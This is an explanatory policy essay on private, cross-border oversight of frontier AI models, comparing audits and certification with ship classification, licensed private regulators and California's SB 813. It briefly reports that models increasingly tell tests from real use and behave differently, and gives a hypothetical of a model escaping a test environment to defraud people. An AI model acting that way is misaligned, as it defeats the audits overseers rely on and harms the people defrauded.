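# Private oversight of frontier AI models across national borders

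## What private oversight across borders has to do

In private oversight of frontier AI, organisations outside government set rules for the developers of the most capable AI models, or check or certify what those developers do. These private governance bodies can be industry standards bodies, non-profits that test models, firms that sell certificates, or private regulators with a government licence. People in nearly every country use models built by companies in very few countries, but a government's jurisdiction (the territory and matters over which it can make and enforce law) mostly stops at its own border. Private bodies might offer a way round that limit because they can sign contracts and sell services abroad.

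### Frontier models and borders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and operate software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category as others improve. Training a model produces what is essentially a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer can keep that file on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or publish it as an open-weight model that anyone can run and inspect.

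The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which few companies can afford. Developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the "notable" models of 2024 and developers in China 24.2%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it meets any of several criteria, such as a training cost above $1 million, so its list extends beyond frontier models. Production of frontier models is probably even more concentrated. But at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

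The *International AI Safety Report* describes four problems that arise from this geography. A system built in one country may cause harm in another, whose government has no say over the rules in the developer's home country. Firms may relocate to escape strict rules (regulatory arbitrage). Some governments have much less capacity than others to govern AI. Incompatible national standards can also split markets or make safety measures less effective. International coordination would ease these problems, but a country that adopts common rules gives up some sovereignty, some freedom to experiment and some room to fit the rules to its own culture. Bengio and colleagues leave open where coordination is worth these losses.

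Their account of cross-border harm outlines mechanisms more than it presents evidence, and it names no frontier developer that has changed country to avoid a rule. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, also thinks companies are likely to seek out permissive jurisdictions, but one example he gives of rules holding back a technology comes from stem-cell research, where the United States fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. His stronger point is that a small number of private companies choose which frontier models to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release them, while states keep their power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves.

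Mismatched standards are easier to document. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, with analysis up to June 2026. It found wide agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The rules differ on what to govern. The American state bills set a high threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. An AI-assisted attack that blacked out a region for a day, killed nobody and cost $200 million might therefore count as a catastrophe under the EU's rules but not under California's. The American states also differ on outside evaluators (people or organisations independent of the developer that test a model or review the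 safety work). Illinois requires developers to use one, whereas California asks them only to disclose whether they did.

### Five tasks

Anyone who oversees a frontier model, whether a ministry or a private body, has to do five things: set a standard, gain access to the model, test it, attach consequences to the result, and get the result accepted in other countries. In a hypothetical case, a company in California builds a model called Heron, and a non-profit evaluator in London examines it. A bank in Australia and a hospital group in Estonia, which is in the EU, want to use it.

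The London evaluator first needs a standard to check Heron against. Brundage and colleagues list the developer's own policies, applicable law and industry best practice. The developer's policies are the easiest to obtain but the weakest standard, because a company can comply with its own policy by promising very little. Published policies also differ in what they cover. In the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, NVIDIA's framework covered persuasion and large-scale discrimination, while OpenAI's covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If Heron's policy doesn't cover manipulation, an audit against that policy gives the Estonian hospital no assurance about a risk that the EU's rules name.

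Evaluators next need access to the model, and the depth of that access varies. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, as when the London team puts ten thousand questions about pathogens to Heron through its public interface. White-box access lets the team inspect the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. The team can then, for instance, switch off part of the network and see whether Heron stops refusing dangerous requests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, arguing that the answers faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access permits stronger attacks and closer interpretation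 of the model. It also adds a third category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test findings. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be the minimum for any audit and still be too little for a rigorous one.

Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access had individually negotiated, confidential contracts that left developers considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of evaluations. When evaluators work across borders, a government can also block their access. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two models, Mythos and Fable. A similar order could lock out British staff in London even if they had a signed contract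 with Heron's developer.

The third task is testing, which is only part of an audit. An audit is a structured check of a model or developer against stated criteria, ending in a reported judgement. The London team reruns a sample of Heron's safety tests, interviews the staff who ran them, and reports whether the company kept to its policy. The more the auditors had to take on trust, the less confidence their judgement deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to express that confidence, and consider the top two unachievable for now. The first level matches the best current practice, and at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

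Even an honest developer and a competent evaluator can get a misleading result. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. Safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language uncommon in the training data, so tests in English in London may miss what happens when patients write in Estonian. An update to Heron's software can also invalidate an audit's conclusion within days or weeks.

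Interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, might provide better evidence. For example, a researcher might trace Heron's refusal of a question to a particular pattern of activations. Explainability means producing reasons that people can read, whether or not those reasons match the computation. A paragraph from Heron on why it scored a loan applicant as risky could satisfy the Australian bank's customer and still misstate the cause. Some proposals would base private oversight on interpretability tools, but Bengio and colleagues warn that current techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when people use them wrongly.

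A bad result must then have consequences for the developer. The London evaluator has no power to fine anyone or to order Heron off the market, but it can publish its findings if its contract allows. In response to the findings, a certification firm can withdraw its certificate, an insurer can raise its premium, the hospital can cancel its order, and a regulator with jurisdiction over the company can open a case.

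The last task is to get the result accepted in other countries. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard, as when a British firm certifies the security of the servers that hold Heron's weights. Accreditation is a formal finding that a certification or testing body is competent, as when a national accreditation authority examines that British firm and approves its methods. The Estonian and Australian authorities can then rely on the certificate or do their own assessment from scratch. A mutual recognition agreement commits them in advance to accept it. Financial auditing has some of these arrangements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American non-profit that inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies, coordinates with audit regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues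 were still proposing an accreditation programme in January 2026.

### Where a private body gets its authority

Private rule-making has a longer record in environmental policy than in AI. *Rethinking Private Authority* (Green, 2014) distinguishes authority that states delegate to private actors from authority that private actors gain by persuading others to adopt their rules. For AI developers, the second kind is useful to divide again, because a signed agreement and a customer's preference bind in different ways. Private authority over developers then has three sources: contract or membership, a state licence, and demand from buyers, insurers or investors.

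Under a contract, Heron's developer agrees to give the London evaluator access. Under membership, the developer joins an industry body and accepts its rules as a condition of belonging. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation if the industry funds it and it makes and applies rules for its own members. Both kinds of agreement work easily across borders because the parties can sign from anywhere. However, they bind only those who sign, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline or leave.

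Under a licensing system, a government designates a private body to assess models or developers, and the law gives the body's decisions their force. In AI policy, such a body is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a version in which developers who opt in to certification gain some protection from lawsuits, but lose it if the IVO finds that they broke the rules. Several licensed IVOs would compete and could operate across American state lines. Working across national borders is harder, because a Californian licence creates no duty for a regulator in Estonia or Australia.

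Customers can demand oversight even if no statute requires it and the developer has signed nothing. Pacific Institute (2013), in a literature review on voluntary standards, uses the term "non-state market driven governance" for systems whose power comes from companies along a supply chain. Green, in an essay for The Regulatory Review, gives the example of Walmart, which wrote sustainability standards for over two hundred products and stops buying from suppliers that fall short. In Heron's case, the Australian bank might refuse to buy without an audit, or its insurer might refuse to cover the bank. This kind of demand can apply wherever the product is sold, but it depends on buyers who care about safety and can tell a serious audit from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers, some of whom now exclude AI harms altogether, the data they need to offer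 cover. That is still mostly a prediction, and several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI. The paper itself cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for their income.

If AI follows the pattern Green found in environmental governance, private oversight between countries is likely to depend more on contracts and market demand than on licences. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, she found that states delegated tasks to private actors persistently but sparingly, and controlled them carefully. States delegated where the powerful ones agreed and a strong international institution could watch the agents, as with the private firms that checked carbon-offset projects under the Kyoto Protocol. Where powerful states disagreed, private actors wrote their own rules,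 among them the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, now the main accounting standard for corporate emissions. Chesterman describes international responses to AI as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding, which looks much closer to the situation where powerful states disagree. However, Green also found that private actors do not appear to write their own rules in order to solve coordination problems, so they may not resolve incompatible national standards, which are one such problem.

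All three sources keep a role for the state. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditing because private auditors can pay higher salaries and grow faster than public agencies, and because it spreads power over AI among more institutions. They also think rival governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors examine their developers, and that independent auditors could act as go-betweens. But a London evaluator is still subject to British law, and a government that distrusts Britain may distrust the evaluator too. Brundage and colleagues consider a purely private system inadequate, and want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent audits.

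Private oversight across borders faces legal, institutional, and technical obstacles. The legal obstacles include the limits of jurisdiction, export controls, trade secrets, and uncertainty about how far national laws apply to conduct or companies abroad. The institutional obstacles concern who pays the private bodies, whether they are competent and independent, and whether anyone can make a reluctant developer take part. The technical obstacles are mainly about whether tests and interpretability tools can establish what a model will do, and whether an evaluator abroad can inspect the weights without putting them at risk of theft.

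## Ship classification: private inspectors recognised by many states

Merchant shipping has used private safety inspectors since the eighteenth century, and most maritime states now rely on them. The industry's geography is a little like that of frontier AI. *Maritime and other transport*, a statistical page from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, counts about 116,000 merchant vessels at the start of 2026. Yards in China, South Korea and Japan built 91% of the tonnage completed in 2025, while the largest registers belong to Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. A ship takes the nationality of the country that registers it. That country, called the flag state, is responsible for the ship's safety wherever it sails.

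### From the drawings to the five-year survey

A classification society is a private organisation that publishes technical rules for ships and checks whether ships meet them. According to *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), the practice began with marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London. In 1760 they formed a committee to get independent assessments of the ships owners wanted to insure. The committee graded each hull A, E, I, O or U. Societies today mostly give a pass or a fail, so a ship is either "in class" or out of it.

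The classification society's engineers first check the ship's drawings against its rules. Its surveyors then visit the factories that supply the steel and engines, watch the construction in the yard and attend the sea trials. If the ship passes, the society assigns it class. Surveyors then inspect the ship every year, with a more thorough survey about halfway through each five-year cycle and a renewal survey at the end that can take several weeks. They measure the thickness of the hull with ultrasound, and the checks get stricter as the ship ages. If corrosion or damage puts the ship below the standard in the rules, they set a deadline for the repair, which the owner must meet to keep class.

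Even so, surveyors inspect only a sample of a ship's structure. IACS says that nobody should expect an annual survey to cover all of it, and that the system depends on owners reporting damage in good faith. It also stresses that a class certificate states only that the ship complies with the rules of the society that issued it, and is not a warranty of safety.

A ship's class is suspended automatically if the owner misses a survey deadline. For an annual survey due on 15 April, the owner has from 16 January to 15 July to get it done. Altering the ship without a surveyor present can also lead to suspension. After six months of suspension, the classification society withdraws class.

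### What states, insurers and ports add

Classification on its own is a private service that the shipowner chooses and pays for. It gets legal force from the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a treaty under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. SOLAS requires a flag state to have its ships surveyed but allows it to entrust the surveys to a "recognised organisation", usually a classification society. Many flag states have too few technical staff to do the surveys themselves, and none in most of the world's ports. When a society does the surveys, a single visit by one surveyor can serve for both the society's own certificate and the one SOLAS requires.

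SOLAS, as the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes it in *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), sets minimum terms for this delegation. The flag state must empower the organisation to require repairs and to carry out inspections when a port state asks. If a ship is unfit to sail and the owner doesn't correct the fault, the organisation should withdraw the certificate and tell the flag state immediately. The flag state remains responsible for the delegated work and must "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency" of the survey.

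The societies have a second layer of checks among themselves. To be a member of IACS, a society must comply with the quality scheme that IACS adopted in 1991, which is now based partly on the IMO's code for recognised organisations. IACS estimates that its twelve current members class over 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade. Because the estimate measures tonnage, a small society with many small, old ships barely affects it. More than 50 organisations worldwide offer some kind of classification.

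When a society suspends or withdraws a ship's class, it publishes the decision and informs the flag state, which generally invalidates the ship's safety certificates. It also tells insurers if they ask. Standard hull insurance ends automatically when a ship loses its class, and a ship without insurance or valid certificates has trouble finding cargo or entering port.

Port inspections are a separate check on both the flag state and the society. A country can board foreign ships in its ports and detain unsafe ones, even if their certificates are in order. The results also affect reputations. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, includes port inspection records among its 19 criteria for rating flag states, as MarineLink reports in *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Panama and Liberia, whose registers are open to foreign owners, each have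 at most one negative mark in the table.

Classification therefore draws on all three sources of private authority: the owner's contract, the flag state's licence and the insurer's demand. A society may lose an owner's fees if it fails the ship, but the owner could lose the use of the ship by ignoring the society.

### Erika, Prestige and the ferry in the Red Sea

The tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It flew the Maltese flag and had moved the year before from Bureau Veritas to RINA, a classification society based in Genoa. French courts convicted RINA of pollution along with the owner, the manager and the oil company Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. Three years after the Erika, the Bahamian-flagged Prestige broke up off Galicia and spilled roughly three times as much oil. Spain sued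 the ship's classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping, in New York and lost because the judges found too little evidence that the society had been reckless.

Both ships were more than twenty years old and had valid class certificates. The disasters drew attention to "class hopping", in which an owner facing expensive repairs moves the ship to a society that will require less work. IACS has an agreement on such transfers, and members such as Türk Loydu (2024) include a transfer procedure in their own requirements. A 2009 EU regulation also bars a society that takes over a ship from issuing certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue surveys and repairs. The European Commission can fine a society that fails in its duties up to 5% of its relevant turnover, or withdraw its recognition. An owner can still use a society outside both IACS and the EU system if some flag state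 will recognise it, which leaves port inspectors as the main check.

The liability question went furthest in a case about the Al Salam Boccaccio 98, a ferry that sank between Saudi Arabia and Egypt in February 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. The ship flew Panama's flag, and RINA had classed and certified it under a contract with Panama. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued RINA in Genoa. RINA argued that it had acted for Panama and so shared the immunity that protects a foreign state from another country's courts.

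The Genoa court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in May 2020. *LG and Others v Rina SpA* held that a task isn't an exercise of public power merely because a state delegated it or because it serves a public purpose. It depends on whether the company used powers that go beyond the ordinary law between private parties. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-641/18 LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), the victims could sue in Italy, and RINA could claim immunity only to the extent that it was exercising Panama's public powers. Lloyd's List's *Compensation claim against Rina can be heard, Italian Supreme Court rules* reports that Italy's Supreme Court also decided that the claims could go ahead in Italy rather than Panama.

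In a judgment published on 17 September 2026, Genoa's civil court ordered RINA to pay more than €60 million to around 700 relatives and survivors, who had asked for about €300 million, as PortNews reports in *Italian class society RINA ordered to pay €60m*. Genova 24's *Naufragio del traghetto Boccaccio, il tribunale di Genova condanna il Rina* (2026) has the fullest account of the technical finding. A fire broke out in the garage, and the captain fought it with water, which drained badly and made the ship lean to starboard. He filled ballast tanks on the port side to right it. On most ships those tanks overflow overboard, but on this one they overflowed into the garage, and the ship capsized. The judge found that RINA had failed to flag this feature, and that nobody had translated the Italian operating instructions into a language the crew understood. He also listed 22 other kinds of negligence.

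RINA disputes the judgment and has appealed, saying that earlier technical, criminal and administrative proceedings blamed the owner and the captain, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا لم تنتهِ قضايا «عبّارة السلام» بمصر*. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that RINA's Egyptian office was in the shipowner's own building when the ship sank. That doesn't prove the survey was lax, but it is an unusual arrangement for an inspector.

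Supporters of private oversight can take some encouragement from the case. An Italian court held an Italian company to account for work it did for Panama on a ship in the Red Sea, whereas a Panamanian civil servant would have had a stronger claim to immunity. The sum is also large enough to matter to RINA, whose net profit in 2025 was €39.7 million. But the judgment came twenty years after the sinking and isn't final, so the threat of a similar one may not do much to make inspectors more careful now.

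### When states inspect for themselves

States don't delegate every kind of safety inspection so freely. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU, to see when public bodies do the work themselves. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity, but not shipping.

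The study divides an audit into three stages, developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and examines who does each. Its main criterion is criticality, which has four components: how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other criteria are how concentrated the market is, how much the public cares and how rare the auditors' skills are. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and concentration were high. For example, American aviation regulators take part in all three stages, whereas private laboratories check radio devices and the public body mostly checks the laboratories.

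Stein and colleagues use this pattern to derive a procedure for deciding who should audit. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, should do critical audits. For other audits, efficiency matters more, and private firms are a sensible choice when there are many audits and little secret information. An auditor selected by the audited company is acceptable only if people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

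For advanced AI, this means public bodies or their appointees should run the safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. A private market under public oversight could handle most governance and security audits and standard benchmark tests. The public side would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. Expert attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a single model could take 10 to 100 people a month.

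The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes works. Their measures are also rough, since they gauge public concern by counting Google News results and uncertainty about risk partly by the length of technical standards. On their scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), which averages all the factors, credit ratings score 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI gets a range from 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of the gap between those two scores. The recommendation for direct public testing therefore depends on accepting the upper part of the range. That seems reasonable for dangerous capabilities, since a mistake could hurt many people who never used the model. But Stein and colleagues also assume a single jurisdiction, so their study can't settle whose public body should test a model that people use in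 a hundred countries.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Private inspectors are defensible for ships because the industry understands most of the risks and has standard tests for them. Without that condition, criticality might suggest public inspectors, since ships can do enormous harm to outsiders. IACS describes the rules as the product of many years of experience with many types of ship, backed by research. A surveyor can take a reading with an ultrasonic gauge and check it against the limit in the rules. Nobody has a comparable measurement for whether Heron, the hypothetical Californian model, would help someone make a pathogen. The ferry shows that even mature rules depend heavily on someone noticing the unusual part, and a new frontier model may have many.

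Ship classification is a reasonable analogy for auditing an AI company and its computers, but a poor one for auditing its model's behaviour. An auditor can check the security of the servers that hold Heron's weights, or the rules on who must sign off a release, against existing standards, much as a ship's hull is checked. Classification societies are also moving into computer security, and MarineLink reports that IACS now has minimum cybersecurity requirements for new ships.

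Boarding in port has no good equivalent for AI models. A ship has to enter other countries' ports to earn money, and there an inspector can examine the hull itself and detain the ship. Heron can serve the hospital in Estonia from a data centre in California. Estonian officials would have only black-box access, and the weights would still be abroad. They could ban Heron's sale, which would affect the developer much as detention affects a shipowner, but a ban would not show whether the model is safe. An open-weight model is easy to inspect, but no authority can detain all the copies.

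Ships also change slowly enough for a five-year cycle to make sense, because steel corrodes far more slowly than developers update their models. A society can suspend class if the owner alters the ship without calling a surveyor. That rule might carry over to AI, with a certifier suspending Heron's certificate if the developer changed the model without notice. Deciding which changes count would be hard, because a developer may alter a model far more often than an owner rebuilds a ship.

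AI certifiers would also have far fewer clients than classification societies. The world has about 62,000 merchant ships above 1,000 gross tons, so a society can usually afford to lose one owner. Stein and colleagues assumed an advanced AI market of six firms, two of which each had a quarter of it. A certifier that offended one of those two might lose a large part of its income. RINA could end up as its client's tenant even in an industry with thousands of owners, so AI certifiers will need stronger protection than classification societies have. But having so few developers also means few audits, so it is more realistic for public bodies to do the critical ones themselves.

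The reason flag states delegate inspection also applies to AI, probably more strongly. Most governments have nobody who could examine a frontier model, and it would be wasteful for a hundred of them to try separately. One competent inspector recognised by many states would be an improvement. Shipping can work this way because the SOLAS treaty specifies what a certificate must establish and what a recognised organisation must be able to do. Frontier AI has no such treaty. But insurers started ship classification long before shipping had a treaty, so demand from insurers could also come before a treaty for AI, if more of them become willing to cover AI harms.

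## Private regulators licensed by governments, and California's SB 813

Even without a treaty like SOLAS, a government can license private inspectors under its own law, and other governments can license the same ones. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have worked on a scheme of this kind, which they call regulatory markets, since 2019. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the AI developers that such regulators would oversee. Their first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguished the scheme from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what regulation must achieve. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes the scheme in full, and the law journal Jurimetrics published an updated text in 2026.

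### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. The first is that legislatures and agencies are too slow, and know too little, to turn a goal such as safety into technical tests. The second is that most governments therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, so people whom voters can't remove make political choices. Leaving safety standards to a private body did no harm in 1836, when the Franklin Institute wrote them for steam boilers, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions. But people disagree about how much discrimination to tolerate in hiring software. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a company to adopt objectives such as fairness but lets the company decide what they mean in practice, which leaves such disagreements unresolved.

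Their most detailed example for frontier models concerns biological weapons. The government first announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which deliberately attacks a model to find out what harm it can do. The government then sets the criteria for a licence, which could start from one general outcome, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists or other non-state groups make certain toxins. A group of experts, acting as the licensing agency, examines the applicants' methods and licenses those it trusts to reach the outcome. Heron's developer chooses one of the licensed companies, pays it and submits to its rules, which can include fines if the government has authorised them. The developer can switch to a rival later. The government keeps checking the regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence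 of any that falls short.

The licence is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom. Every regulator has to reach the same outcome to stay in business, so regulators should compete on cost and convenience rather than by lowering quality. Hadfield and Clark also expect the prospect of profit to attract engineers and investors to inventing better tests, which they think governments are bad at even when they can hire good engineers.

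This approach depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. With self-driving cars, it can count accidents and see whether one regulator's clients have more of them. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that also uses numbers, requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a set it should answer. But governments don't want to wait for biological attacks to find out how well a regulator prevents them. The experts would instead be judging the regulator's methods, which takes much of the knowledge that this approach assumes the government lacks. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical staff and pay for serious oversight.

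The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. Under the scheme, a government could supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. For frontier models, there might be about as many regulators as developers, which would remove this advantage. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies can't sustain a competitive market for regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and has to be at risk of losing some of them. The scheme may suit hiring software or facial recognition better than frontier models.

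### One regulator, several licences

Private regulators in this scheme can apply for licences in any number of countries. Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with seven imaginary regulators of facial recognition software, which has to work equally well for different groups. Regulators 1 to 3 check whether the training data represents the population. Regulators 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the software's results, and regulator 7 asks panels of ordinary people, similar to juries, whether test cases look fair. In the example, Canada licenses all seven. Japan distrusts the panels and licenses only regulators 1 to 6, while the United Arab Emirates distrusts checks on training data and licenses only regulators 4 to 7.

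A company that hires regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan. One that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, and one that hires regulator 7 has to either forgo selling in Japan or pay for a second regulator. Each country keeps its own targets, so regulator 4 might apply a stricter threshold in Japan than in Canada, but the company still deals with one regulator and one set of methods.

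This is easier for governments than agreeing on common rules. An international effort to harmonise the regulation of medical devices began in 1992 and failed after twenty years, partly because countries couldn't coordinate the necessary changes to their laws. Under regulatory markets, Japan doesn't need the Emirates' agreement. A poorer country can license a regulator that Canada has already examined, and can later withdraw the licence. In Heron's case, the London evaluator could hold licences from Australia and the EU and produce most of its evidence once for both.

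Hadfield and Clark recognize that countries' freedom to choose would be limited in practice. A company that wants to sell in Japan without hiring a second regulator would lobby Japan to accept regulator 7. They also suggest that access to global markets could pressure countries to adopt common standards, much as China had to change some of its laws to join the World Trade Organization. A small country may have to either accept the regulators that large countries have licensed or go without the product.

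The example also leaves out access. A facial recognition company can hand over its software for testing in three countries without causing alarm. But if the evidence about Heron requires white-box access, an Australian licence doesn't oblige the United States to let an Australian or British team see the weights. Holding several licences saves duplicate work only after someone has obtained the evidence, and an American export order of the kind that blocked foreigners from Mythos and Fable would stop a regulator from obtaining it, however many foreign licences it held.

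### A model of the incentives

Licensing regulators won't achieve much if they can make more money by doing the job badly. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this problem using evolutionary game theory, in which players try strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Its model has 50 AI companies, 50 private regulators and a government that decides how to reward the regulators.

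The companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips its safety work moves faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. A regulator can invest in good tests and staff and catch some of the unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none. An unsafe company that gets caught has to slow down. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they act, so they can be safe always, never, or only when the regulator is good.

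In Bova and colleagues' main example, skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster. A good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Winning the race is worth 100 (for each unit of time that safe development takes), and safety work costs 1. Under a bad regulator, two safe companies earn 49 each and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. But a company that becomes safe while its rival stays unsafe loses the race and earns −1, so neither wants to go first. Under a good regulator, the company that becomes safe earns 39 because the regulator often slows the rival, while staying unsafe earns at most about 25. One good regulator is therefore enough to change both companies' behavior.

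Before any government reward, a regulator's payoff is −1 if it regulates well and 0 if it regulates badly. Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that a regulator catches, and companies behave safely only when their regulator is good. A good regulator finds no unsafe companies, collects no bounty and stays at −1. A bad regulator has unsafe clients but can't catch them, so it stays at 0 and does better than the good one. Raising the bounty to 2 helps only while companies remain reckless. A good regulator then earns 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2, but its payoff falls back to −1 once its clients learn to behave safely.

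Bova and colleagues recommend a different scheme, which they call vigilant incentives. The government pays the 1.2 in advance for every company a regulator oversees, and takes it back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. With the same companies, the good regulator keeps the payment and earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The bad one loses the payment and earns 0, so now it pays to be good. In general the payment $g$ has to satisfy

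$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{1 - p_l^2},$$

where $r_h$ and $r_l$ are the profits of good and bad regulators before the reward, and $p_l$ is a bad regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. Here that chance is zero, so the payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of doing the job properly.

When Bova and colleagues let the players learn over time, the bounty had almost no effect. Regulators stopped investing, and companies behaved as they would have without regulators. With vigilant incentives, many regulators became good and companies were safer. But some regulators relaxed once all their clients were behaving, and unsafe behaviour came back.

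In Bova and colleagues' model, a government that inspects companies itself, and catches as many unsafe ones as a good private regulator would, is better at preventing unsafe behaviour. It eliminates that behaviour in the cases where society wants companies to be safe and they wouldn't choose to be. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market, because the government also punishes companies for risks that society would accept, which slows down useful products. Private regulators give up in those cases because they can't earn the reward. But Bova and colleagues also find that overregulation is no longer an important worry when accidents would do enough harm to outsiders. That result seems to support public inspectors for AI models that might help someone start an epidemic, and Stein and colleagues' comparison of auditing regimes also supports public inspectors.

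The recommendation is also demanding, because the government can take back a payment only if it finds the unsafe behaviour that its regulator missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a government that understands the newest systems and monitors companies independently. They also assume that good regulators affect all companies equally, and note that this fails if countries set different requirements or some don't regulate at all. Companies in the model don't choose their regulator. The likelihood that they would pay more for a lenient one is included only as part of the difference in profits between good and bad regulators.

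### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the competing private bodies and the government licence, but lets developers choose whether to join. Those who do are protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits by people who say someone wrongfully harmed them or their property. The protection covers only harm that customers cause by misusing a model. Pensioners couldn't sue a certified developer if a criminal used Heron to defraud them, but they could if Heron escaped from a test environment and defrauded them on its own.

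Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. Nobody can sue the telephone company because a fraudster made calls, and he thinks general-purpose AI has so many uses that holding developers responsible for all misuse would make them liable for much of the world's wrongdoing. He also considers lawsuits a poor way to set safety standards. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few precedents, and by his account victims receive only about half of what defendants pay. He wants the private bodies to examine the whole company, including its internal practices, because developers update their models too often for a certificate on one model to mean much.

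The analogy with the telephone has a weakness that Ball partly acknowledges. Many of the industries with this kind of protection from lawsuits are also among the most heavily regulated in the United States, so regulation still protected customers who gave up some of their ability to sue. Under his proposal, a developer would give up nothing until it chose to join, and it would join only if it feared lawsuits more than audits.

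The exchange offers a developer less across borders. An American statute can protect Heron's developer in American courts, but a patient in Estonia could sue under Estonian law, and Estonia has no reason to accept an American private body's opinion as a defence. Protection from lawsuits at home could still persuade a developer to undergo an audit whose results are useful abroad, unless the developer already has little to fear from courts.

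### SB 813, from draft to statute

California came close to adopting something like Ball's exchange. The March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the developer had acted with intent. This protection was broader than the one Ball proposed, which covered only misuse by customers.

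The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was then a fellow. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. The committee's analysis criticised the bill's handling of independence. Each applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry, the bill set no threshold for how much was enough, and the attorney general could not change an applicant's plan. The analysis also objected to immunity in principle, because it leaves injured people to bear their own losses and gives companies less reason to be careful. The state's chamber of commerce and its association of consumer lawyers, which seldom agree about liability, both opposed the bill. The committee nevertheless approved it 10 to 0.

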